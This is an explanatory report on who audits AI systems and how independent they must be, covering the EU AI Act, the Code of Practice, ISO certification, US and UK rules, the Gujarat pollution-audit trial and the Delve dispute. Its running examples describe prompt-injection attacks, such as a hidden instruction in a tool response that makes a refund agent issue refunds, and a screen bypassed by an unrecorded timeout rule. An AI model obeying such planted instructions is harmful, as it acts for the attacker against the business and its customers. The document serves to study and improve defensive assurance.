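Owotogbe and colleagues want a new assessment when the model, data, users, attacks or deployment conditions change. The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors verify that significant changes trigger new assessments. The retailer still has to name someone to watch for those changes. It could also set its application to block any model version without a test result on file. Tests of the classifier alone would remain valid, so only the trials of the whole agent would need repeating.

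#### Either company may do it, and neither does

The supplier sells an optional filter for prompt injection and leaves it off unless a customer asks for it. The retailer's engineers assume that the filter is on. Both companies are following the contract, which allows "either party" to screen tool responses.

HITRUST, which runs an information security certification programme, divides the work more carefully. Its AI security certification has up to 44 requirements, and a company that builds on a supplier's model can inherit the supplier's results in full for four of them and in part for 21. The other 19 include duties that belong only to the company building the application, "dual" duties that each company performs separately, and "joint" duties that they perform together, such as agreeing on security terms in a contract. A company can inherit a result only if the supplier takes part in the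 inheritance programme and has had the requirement assessed.

Even HITRUST assigns one category of duties to the platform provider "and/or" the model's creator, which could leave the same gap between two suppliers. A safer contract would say who is responsible by default. For example, the retailer could have to screen every tool response unless the supplier confirms in writing that its filter is on, and to test that filter before relying on it.

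### When one person would hold both roles

If the retailer had only one engineer and couldn't afford a laboratory, that engineer would build the classifier, test it and judge the results. A small team can't remove this conflict of interest, but it can give some of the decisions to other people or make them earlier.

The head of customer service can set the limits on successful attacks and false alarms and decide whether to launch, since neither task requires programming. If the limits aren't set before any testing starts, an engineer who finds the night before launch that 3% of attacks succeed may be tempted to decide that 3% is acceptable.

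The engineer can also write the tests from the requirement and save a dated copy before writing the classifier. This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient test later, but the tests still won't cover problems the engineer didn't think of.

Using attacks written by other people helps with that. The engineer could set aside part of a published collection of attacks and not look at it until the classifier is finished. A colleague in customer service could spend an afternoon trying to talk the agent into a refund, and might know tricks from real customers that the engineer has never heard of. Two small companies could also test each other's agents if they agree beforehand to report failures frankly. If there are two engineers, each can build one component and test the one the other built.

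If there is money for only one day of outside help, it is probably best spent on an adaptive attack on the finished agent. The engineer may lack the skills for this and will find it hard to imagine attacks on a design that already seems sound to them. The engineer can check that the logs are complete fairly well without help.

The company can also reduce the stakes by having an employee approve each refund the agent proposes. The engineer's report should state that the same person built and tested the screen, so that customers don't mistake a self-check for an outside audit.

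## When must the auditor be independent of the developer?

In most cases the law lets developers check their own AI systems. The furniture retailer described earlier chose to hire an outside laboratory, since EU law doesn't treat a refund agent as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its developer can still do the whole assessment itself. Independent assessment is compulsory for some biometric systems, certain products such as many medical devices, and many US defence contractors.

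### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

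Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, though a hidden instruction that triggers a refund is clearly an attempt to alter a system's outputs. It also sets no pass mark comparable to the attacker strengths in Common Criteria. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. Whoever assesses the system therefore has to decide how much resistance is "appropriate", and for most high-risk systems that person works for the provider.

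Some companies can meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act through the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's security law for digital products. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It confirms that a system covered by both laws can count as meeting that duty if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions.

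### Systems that providers assess themselves

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight groups of high-risk uses. For every group except the first, biometrics, *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", a conformity assessment with no outside body. These seven groups include hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a copy of the Act's text from a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the procedure in three steps. First, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act. Next, the provider examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it confirms that the development process and the monitoring after launch match the documentation. These steps do not bar the engineer who wrote the documentation from examining it.

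Article 43 of the EU AI Act gives notified bodies, the outside assessors that EU governments designate, no part in assessing high-risk systems for hiring and education. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the law as stricter than it is, with notified bodies evaluating these systems before deployment.

In the European Commission's text of *Recital 125*, professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the risks of AI were different, so lawmakers considered it appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven groups without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

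### When a notified body has to be involved

For biometric systems, whether the auditor must be independent depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards a company can follow to show that it complies with an EU law. The Commission can issue "common specifications" as a substitute.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| The seven other groups in Annex III, such as hiring or credit | The provider |
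| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied a harmonised standard or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where there is no standard or specification, or the provider has not fully applied it | A notified body |
| A product under listed EU safety laws, such as a medical device | Whoever that product's own law requires |

A company that sells software for recognising callers' emotions from their voices, for example, needs a notified body to do the assessment if no standard exists when the rules start to apply. Once a suitable standard is available, the company can do the assessment itself if it follows the whole standard. Publishing a standard can therefore reduce outside checking. This makes some sense, because a detailed standard leaves less room for judgement, but a company can still apply one carelessly.

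The rule for the other seven groups doesn't follow this logic. For example, a provider of hiring software may assess itself even if there is no standard to follow.

An AI component of a product normally counts as high-risk under this part of the AI Act if it has a safety function and the product's own law requires third-party assessment. Some of those laws, however, let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. The European Union made clear in the Omnibus that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI. They can use it only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

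### What a notified body can see and refuse

Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, they get full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. They can demand more evidence or more tests, and must run their own tests if the provider's don't satisfy them.

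This is weaker than Common Criteria, where the evaluator tests the product at every assurance level. A notified body doesn't have to run its own tests if it finds the provider's convincing. That could be a serious weakness for prompt injection, since the retailer's engineers had 2,000 tests that looked convincing and an undocumented rule that let responses through unscreened.

The notified body can get access to the trained model only after it has tried every other reasonable way of verifying compliance, found them insufficient and given reasons for its request. A provider that builds its system on a rented model might not have the model to hand over. The Omnibus requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. This should help a small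 software firm more than asking a large AI company for better contract terms, although the two companies still have to agree on what access is necessary.

If the system doesn't comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Each application must include a declaration that the provider hasn't lodged it with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several and use the most favourable decision.

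The notified body also carries out periodic audits after it issues a certificate. The provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. As with certificate maintenance under Common Criteria, this depends on the provider recognising that a change matters. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes the provider specified in advance don't trigger a new assessment.

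### How independent a notified body has to be

The European Commission's text of *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do consultancy that might compromise their judgement. A notified body that advised the emotion-recognition company on how to resist attacks therefore probably couldn't certify the resulting system.

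The article also requires each body to have permanent access to enough people who understand the relevant kinds of AI, data and legal requirements. After the Omnibus, a body must also use a list of codes to specify which technologies it wants to assess. Agentic AI falls under a code for "other emerging AI technologies", so a body approved for image recognition wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess an agent.

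Each country has an authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 28*. Unlike a Common Criteria laboratory, a notified body issues the certificate itself.

The provider may choose any notified body with the right designation, and in the ordinary case it pays the fee. In IEEE's terms, this gives the assessor technical independence and much of the managerial kind, but not full financial independence. There are two exceptions:

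- For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.
- The Omnibus made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, responsible for outside assessments of certain systems. These include systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the job at once if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly.

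### The postponed dates

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Commission (2025) had proposed a delay because countries were slow to designate authorities and assessment bodies and the harmonised standards weren't ready.

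The delay has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before then also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch its emotion-recognition software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without any conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

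Few AI products keep the same design for long. But the exemption gives companies a reason to describe a change as minor, and no notified body will be involved yet to disagree.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that other companies build on. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

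The Code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of a model's behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's appendices commit companies to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, so that they can test the model itself and not just the filters around it.

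A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Both exemptions are sensible in principle, because repeating an evaluation of a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts. But the company first judges whether two models are comparable and how hard it has to look for evaluators. A shortage of evaluators would also excuse more companies just when more models needed checking.

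That could happen soon. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting write that they expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They also warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changes the threshold.

The Code treats security as a separate subject. Companies commit to protecting their models, above all against theft of the weights, and the Code lists independent security reviews among the methods for checking this protection. These reviews need different experts from reviews of a model's behavior, because testing whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon does not show whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers.

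Under the Code, the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. The Code involves no certificate, so an evaluator can't withhold one. It also covers only the model, so it doesn't require anyone to test the hospital's booking chatbot.

### Certified management systems

Many companies will use an outside auditor for certification long before any law requires one. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires internal audits at planned intervals. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, but they may be its own employees.

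A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for these bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and adds requirements on competence in AI. Under the general standard, a certification body can't offer consultancy on management systems. If it carries out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client.

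A management system certificate doesn't show that the product was tested. If the retailer applied for one, the auditor would check that someone had assessed the refund agent's risks, that each risk had an owner and that the company reviewed incidents. The auditor wouldn't write 300 prompt injections and try them on the agent. A careful auditor might still discover the rule that let responses through after two seconds by asking for the change's approval record and learning that there wasn't one, but only if they happened to pick that change.

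The certificate is still useful to a customer, because a company that tracks its changes and investigates its failures will probably have safer products than one that doesn't. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies requires them to examine both the management system and the documentation of each AI system, because neither examination can replace the other.

ISO/IEC 42006 governs the auditor's impartiality, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that it doesn't address auditors whose AI tools run on the same model as the system they are checking, or evidence that the developer could have altered. The paper finds the same omission in the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically but doesn't require the logs to reveal tampering.

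### The United States

American rules on AI mostly require disclosure. The main duties in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fall on large developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

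New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to California's law. Neither law, as signed, lets an outside auditor stop a release.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The EU does not require an outside audit for hiring tools, but the New York audit examines only bias and does not assess security.

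The US Department of Defense has the clearest ladder from self-assessment to outside assessment. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how contractors protect sensitive government information:

| Level | Information involved | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as many technical drawings | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, as the contract specifies, every three years |
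| 3 | Controlled information that needs protection from the most capable attackers | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At Level 2, the requirements are the same whether the contractor assesses itself or an outsider does. The department decides which check it wants depending on the contract. Like OWASP's levels, this separates how much security is needed from who verifies it, but here the buyer decides who verifies it. A senior official at the contractor must also affirm each year that the company still complies, and a false statement can lead to legal action. The department's schedule makes outside assessment a routine condition for Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026.

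CMMC covers the contractor's computer systems, not the behaviour of its AI. A contractor could hold a Level 2 certificate and still run an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress directed the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, as an extension of frameworks such as CMMC. Using the same levels for those requirements would make sense, but the outside assessors would have to learn a different kind of testing.

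### The United Kingdom

The UK government has a roadmap for third-party AI assurance and is trying to professionalise the field before making outside checks compulsory. Public-sector teams have a toolkit from September 2026 for assessing the risks of their own projects. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

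### Who chooses, who pays and who can refuse

The word "independent" covers very different arrangements. The table runs roughly from self-certification to assessment by a public authority.

| Rule | Who chooses the outside auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control; CMMC self-assessment | There is none | The developer bears its own costs | Nothing |
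| California's and New York's laws on powerful models | The developer, if it wants one | The parties decide | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's provider | The parties decide | To endorse the model, but not its release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company | The company | A voluntary certificate |
| CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | The contractor, from accredited assessors | The contractor | A certificate that the contractor needs to win the contract |
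| EU notified body, ordinary case | The provider | The provider | A certificate that the provider needs to sell the system |
| EU notified body acting for the Commission | The Commission | The provider | The same certificate |
| EU biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The law names a public authority | Article 43 doesn't specify | The same certificate |
| CMMC Level 3 | The Department of Defense, which uses its own staff | The department, for its assessors | A certificate that the contractor needs to win the contract |

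Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Grade 0 is self-review, and grade 1 is review by a second team under the same management. At grade 2, the auditor is a separate organisation that the developer pays. At grade 3, someone other than the developer appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They place the AI Act's internal control at grade 1 and its notified bodies at grade 3.

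Both grades seem too high. Internal control doesn't require a second team, so a small provider could be at grade 0. An ordinary notified body has enforceable access and answers to a national authority, but the provider selects and pays it, which fits the description of grade 2. When the Commission appoints the assessor, the arrangement comes closer to grade 3, because the provider no longer chooses the assessor, although it still pays. Of the EU's arrangements, only assessment by a public authority clearly removes both the provider's choice of assessor and its role as client. Experiments would have to test whether paying the auditor changes the findings.

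Whether the auditor can block a release also matters. An evaluator under the Code of Practice may have more expertise and better access to the model than a notified body, but the company can release the model over the evaluator's objections. A notified body can keep a product off the market even if its staff ran no attacks on it.

### The case for self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment point first to the shortage of qualified people, which is also the EU's reason for limiting outside assessment. Suppose 2,000 hiring, education and credit systems needed an assessment, and 20 notified bodies could each complete 25 a year. Assessing all the systems would take four years, and many would have changed before anyone looked at them. Under that pressure, notified bodies might also hire people who knew too little about AI and pass systems they didn't understand.

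The second argument is cost. A large AI company can afford an outside assessment, but the fee might keep a small firm out of the market. The European Commission warned that missing standards and late designations would significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

Internal teams are also faster and know more about the system. Verma and colleagues describe the main use of internal teams as quality assurance, where developers can act on a finding and improve the system step by step. External auditors who arrive after launch may find a problem only after it has done harm, and repairs can then take a long time. A provider that assesses itself is still accountable, because it takes legal responsibility for its assessment and the authorities can investigate and fine it later.

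### The case against it

The opposing view is that an assessment by the developer can't give outsiders the confidence they need. Verma and colleagues report that outside stakeholders and the public don't see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely share the results. Without those results, a customer can't distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one.

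Enforcement after launch only partly addresses this. An authority can investigate a hiring tool if it has reason to be suspicious, but an applicant rejected because of a poisoned data set will probably never find out why. The people harmed by a high-risk system often didn't buy it, and they can't test it or negotiate a contract with its provider. For them, an independent assessment before launch may be the only check by someone who doesn't profit from the sale.

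Critics can also argue that waiting for enough auditors before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely, because laboratories train staff for work they expect to sell. On this view, few will prepare to assess hiring software if no law requires anyone to buy the service.

The shortage of assessors justifies phasing in outside assessment, but not permanently exempting whole categories of use. CMMC reserves its scarce assessors for the contracts where a failure would do the most damage. The EU assigns them mainly by type of technology, so a tool that guesses callers' moods may need an outside assessor while one that decides who gets a loan does not. The Commission already has the power to change this, and the new start date of December 2027 gives it time to find out which assessors could take on the work.

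## Do independent auditors find more, and does it matter who pays them?

Auditors report far more truthfully when the company under audit can't choose them or bargain over their fee, and when someone re-checks their work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. All the auditors in that trial came from outside the factories, however, so it doesn't show whether outsiders find more than a company's own staff would. There is much less evidence on that question, especially for AI.

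### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with a high potential for pollution. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, by 2009 the auditors, the factories and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

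Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different set of rules with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
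| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of research money |
| Fee per audit | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks that could affect the auditor | None | Engineering colleges took new measurements after a random 20% of visits |

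The researchers also had the colleges take measurements at plants under the old rules, so they could compare the auditors' figures with the colleges' in both groups. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, 29% of audit reports under the old rules falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

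The figures for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, show that auditors falsely reported many readings as just below the limit. Under the old rules, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. They placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Under the new rules, auditors still misreported some results, but much less often. They placed 39% of readings in that range, when the true figure was 14%.

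Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more accurately at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Average particulates dropped from more than 250 parts per million to just under 200, still above the limit of 150. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the trial, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its own scheme in January 2015.

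### Was it the money?

Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their trial can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Each change could plausibly have helped.

Random assignment removed the reward for leniency, because plants could no longer rehire auditors who had been lenient. The higher fee let auditors afford to do honest work. A full audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors on the old average fee of 24,000 had probably skipped some tests. Several of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back on auditing and moved into consultancy because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

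The re-checks made cheating risky, even though the colleges repeated only one visit in five. An auditor with five plants would make 15 visits a year. If the colleges picked visits independently, they had about a 3.5% chance of re-checking none of the 15 (0.8^15 ≈ 0.035).

In the permanent version that Duflo and colleagues recommended, the plants would still fund the audits by paying a charge into the central pool, but the regulator would assign the auditors and set their fees. Similarly, under the EU arrangement described earlier, the provider pays for the assessor but the Commission appoints it. The trial gives some reason to think that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but it didn't test the two separately.

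More checking without better incentives seems to have achieved less than the new audit rules. In a second part of the experiment, retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections, which raised the number of government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year. Inspected plants received more than twice as many citations for violations, but costly penalties such as closure hardly increased. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.06, so the extra inspections could have worked as well as the new audit rules or not at all.

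### What carries over to AI security

An AI developer that hires a security laboratory can negotiate the fee down and switch laboratories after a harsh report, just as a Gujarat factory could with its auditor. J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would work in other audit markets. They seem likely to reduce outright dishonesty, but less likely to improve audits that are honest but shallow.

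The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's measurement by repeating it with the same equipment and procedure, usually within about a week. A second laboratory could check part of a security audit the same way, by running the first laboratory's 300 recorded attacks on the same release and comparing the results. This would expose an auditor who had invented the results, but not one who had chosen easy attacks.

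Having the second laboratory write new attacks would test the first laboratory's choice of attacks, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose a system has one serious flaw and any competent auditor has a 50% chance of finding it. Two honest auditors would then disagree half the time. If the second laboratory found the flaw after the first had missed it, nobody could tell from that one case whether the first had been lazy or unlucky.

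A better method for software is to plant a flaw and see whether the auditor reports it, much as an employer might slip an extra $20 into the till to see whether the cashier reports it. Duflo and colleagues discuss this idea but couldn't use it in Gujarat, where it would have meant asking some factories to pollute more. It would be easy on a test copy of an AI agent, where the planted flaw could be a tool whose responses skip the screen for prompt injection.

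Suppose that a conscientious auditor finds half of planted flaws and a careless one finds 10%. If 20 flaws are planted over several audits and an auditor must find at least six to pass, the conscientious auditor would fail about 2% of the time and the careless one would pass about 1% of the time. However, auditors might get good at spotting planted flaws without getting better at finding natural ones. The developer would also have to help plant the flaws, and could tip off the auditor.

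Audits of AI agents may also have weaker consequences than those in Gujarat. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water, and almost 10% of plants had lost their utilities for some period in the year before the trial. Accurate reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up. An accurate report on an AI agent might go only to the developer, who could launch the agent without acting on it.

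The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, but the auditors have no agreed measure to apply. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms for one duty, giving users a way to declare that a post is commercial. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they understood the duty differently and varied in how rigorously they checked it. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), which covers the reports on 19 platforms and search engines, also found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency.

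This doesn't prove that the auditors were lenient, because all eight platforms may have complied. But a reader can't tell from the verdicts whether they did, and a second auditor with yet another interpretation of the duty wouldn't settle the question. An OWASP requirement to screen tool responses has no stated pass mark, so it leaves auditors the same freedom to decide what counts as compliance.

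### Most published AI audits lack an independent auditor

Little research on AI audits is comparable to the Gujarat trial. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews papers on audits that go beyond the model to examine how an AI system's parts work together, or how the system fits its surroundings. The hospital's booking chatbot would need this kind of audit, because a malicious referral letter could get through a gap between two companies' defences.

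They searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After software removed duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts. Two matching votes decided whether a document was read in full, and the reviewers discussed any disagreement. They kept 58 documents, more than a third of them about healthcare.

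Davis and colleagues compared these audits with aviation, where auditors are external and independent, follow an established standard, and test the whole system when the risk concerns the whole system. The AI audits met the last condition almost by definition, since the reviewers had selected them for it. They did badly on the other two:

| Question | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Does the audit have an external, independent auditor? | Most do not; there is no exact count |
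| Does the document use the word "auditor"? | 45% do, often without giving the auditor's position or qualifications |
| Do the system's developers take part in the audit? | In 47% |
| Does the audit refer to an established standard or certification? | In fewer than 5%, which means two documents at most |
| Has anyone carried out the audit? | About two-thirds of the documents only propose or outline an approach |

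Davis and colleagues also report that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach. This figure may be unreliable, because it appears to be what remains after subtracting the 26% that discuss a role for outside vendors. If so, an audit by university researchers that never mentioned a vendor might count as internal.

The last row of the table probably explains much of the rest. Someone who outlines a new method in a journal has no client yet, so they have little reason to specify who would hire the auditor. The review also describes academic writing up to late 2024 more than commercial practice. It left out ISO and IEEE standards, and the databases it searched would miss most of the reports that security laboratories write for clients. It therefore doesn't show that 95% of the AI audits companies buy today follow no standard.

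The finding still makes it hard to tell whether independent auditors catch more. Researchers would need many completed audits of similar systems, some by insiders and some by outsiders, to compare. Most of these 58 documents don't contain a completed audit, and the completed audits measure different things. Across all 58, Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that the audits are said to assess, from accuracy to trust.

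Meeting all three aviation conditions would not guarantee safety either. Davis and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, even though independent audits are compulsory in aviation.

### Would certified companies have fewer breaches?

Comparing the number of security breaches at companies with and without a certificate is less informative to a buyer than it seems, because companies choose whether to apply for one.

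Suppose there are 1,000 careful companies, of which 2% suffer a breach each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 10% do. Most careful companies get a certificate and most careless ones don't bother. Suppose also that the certificate has no effect whatsoever on security:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 800 | 200 |
| Careless companies | 200 | 800 |
| Expected breaches in a year | 36 | 84 |
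| Breach rate | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The certified companies have fewer than half as many breaches as the uncertified ones, even though the certificate did nothing to prevent them. The certificate might still help a buyer pick out careful suppliers, but requiring the careless companies to get one wouldn't make them any safer.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of certification. A company that holds medical records attracts more attackers, and its customers are more likely to insist on a certificate. A certified company may also keep better logs to satisfy its auditor, and so discover breaches that another company would miss. Either effect would make certified companies look less secure than they are.

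Researchers can adjust for a company's size, industry and type of data, but not easily for how much its managers care about security. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning plants at random. A regulator with too few assessors could similarly draw lots to decide which systems get an outside assessment first. If 8% of unassessed companies suffered a breach each year and assessment halved that, the regulator would need about 550 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

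It could manage with fewer if it attacked every system itself at the end, as the Gujarat researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. The outcome shouldn't be taken from the auditors' own reports, which in Gujarat would have led readers to believe that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates.

### When a vendor stands between the company and its auditor

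The false readings in Gujarat are a well-documented case of clients shaping what auditors report. A dispute over the start-up Delve raises a similar concern in a field much closer to AI, although no court or regulator has confirmed the central allegation against the company.

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and show that they comply with privacy laws. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company was valued at $300 million and marketed the service as AI-powered. In March 2026 an anonymous author, described by MIT's student newspaper as a former client (The Tech, 2026), published a long attack on the company. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved the reports without real scrutiny.

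| Allegation | Delve's position |
|---|---|
| It fabricated evidence of its customers' security | It denies the allegations and calls them "falsified" |
| It wrote the auditors' conclusions | It doesn't issue reports and has never signed one; independent auditors do that |
| Different customers received identical reports | The similarities come from standard industry templates, which are only a starting point |
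| Its "US-based" auditors were fronts for foreign firms that approve anything | It connects customers with independent auditors |

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that gathers information and helps customers meet requirements. According to a news timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve also compared itself to tax preparation software and claimed that an internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer.

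Delve has since conceded some failings. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest summarising an April TechCrunch report, says Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. Co-founder Karun Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve and its backer Y Combinator also parted ways. These steps suggest some of the audits were poor, but they don't establish that Delve wrote their conclusions.

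Delve's reply doesn't fully answer the allegation about who wrote the conclusions either, because a firm can sign a report that somebody else drafted. The comparison with tax software works for the evidence, since customers may use any tool to organise their own records, but not for the auditor's opinion, which is supposed to be independent of both the customer and the customer's software.

Even if Delve is right on every disputed point, its business model creates a conflict of interest. A vendor that promises fast compliance and introduces customers to auditors will tend to favour auditors who work fast and rarely object. Those auditors then depend on the vendor for a steady supply of clients, which gives it more influence over them than any single factory had over its auditor in Gujarat. Impartiality rules that cover only the auditor's relationship with the audited company could miss this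 conflict.

A hospital that receives such a report from a software supplier can ask who introduced the auditor, which tests the auditor ran itself and how much the audit cost. In Gujarat, the price alone would have been a warning, because the average fee didn't cover the necessary tests. The hospital could also compare the report with one that the same auditor wrote for another company. Auditors normally reuse wording when they describe their method, but any shared wording in the results needs an explanation.

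### Do outsiders know too little?

A developer could accept all this and still argue that an insider who understands the system is more useful, even if biased, than an honest outsider who doesn't. This is a serious objection in AI security. The retailer's auditor, for example, learned about the rule that let responses through after two seconds only because an engineer mentioned it.

The Gujarat trial gives the objection little support. Random assignment must have sent many auditors to plants they had never seen, while plants under the old rules could keep the same auditor for up to three years. The randomly assigned auditors were still more accurate. But this result may not apply to security audits, because finding a hidden route around a security control requires much more knowledge of the particular system than sampling a chimney requires of the factory.

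Some of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed suggest that insiders' knowledge matters. In one audit of an AI system for reading medical scans, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reviewing every case where the system had failed. In another, outside researchers worked with the hiring company Pymetrics but had to limit their audit to one product because they couldn't get access to the others.

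Poor records put outside auditors at a further disadvantage because they can't fill the gaps from memory, as the developer's own engineers can until they change jobs. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

Insiders don't always know the system well either. When AstraZeneca commissioned an audit of its AI development, outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. The software firm that rents its model faces the same limits.

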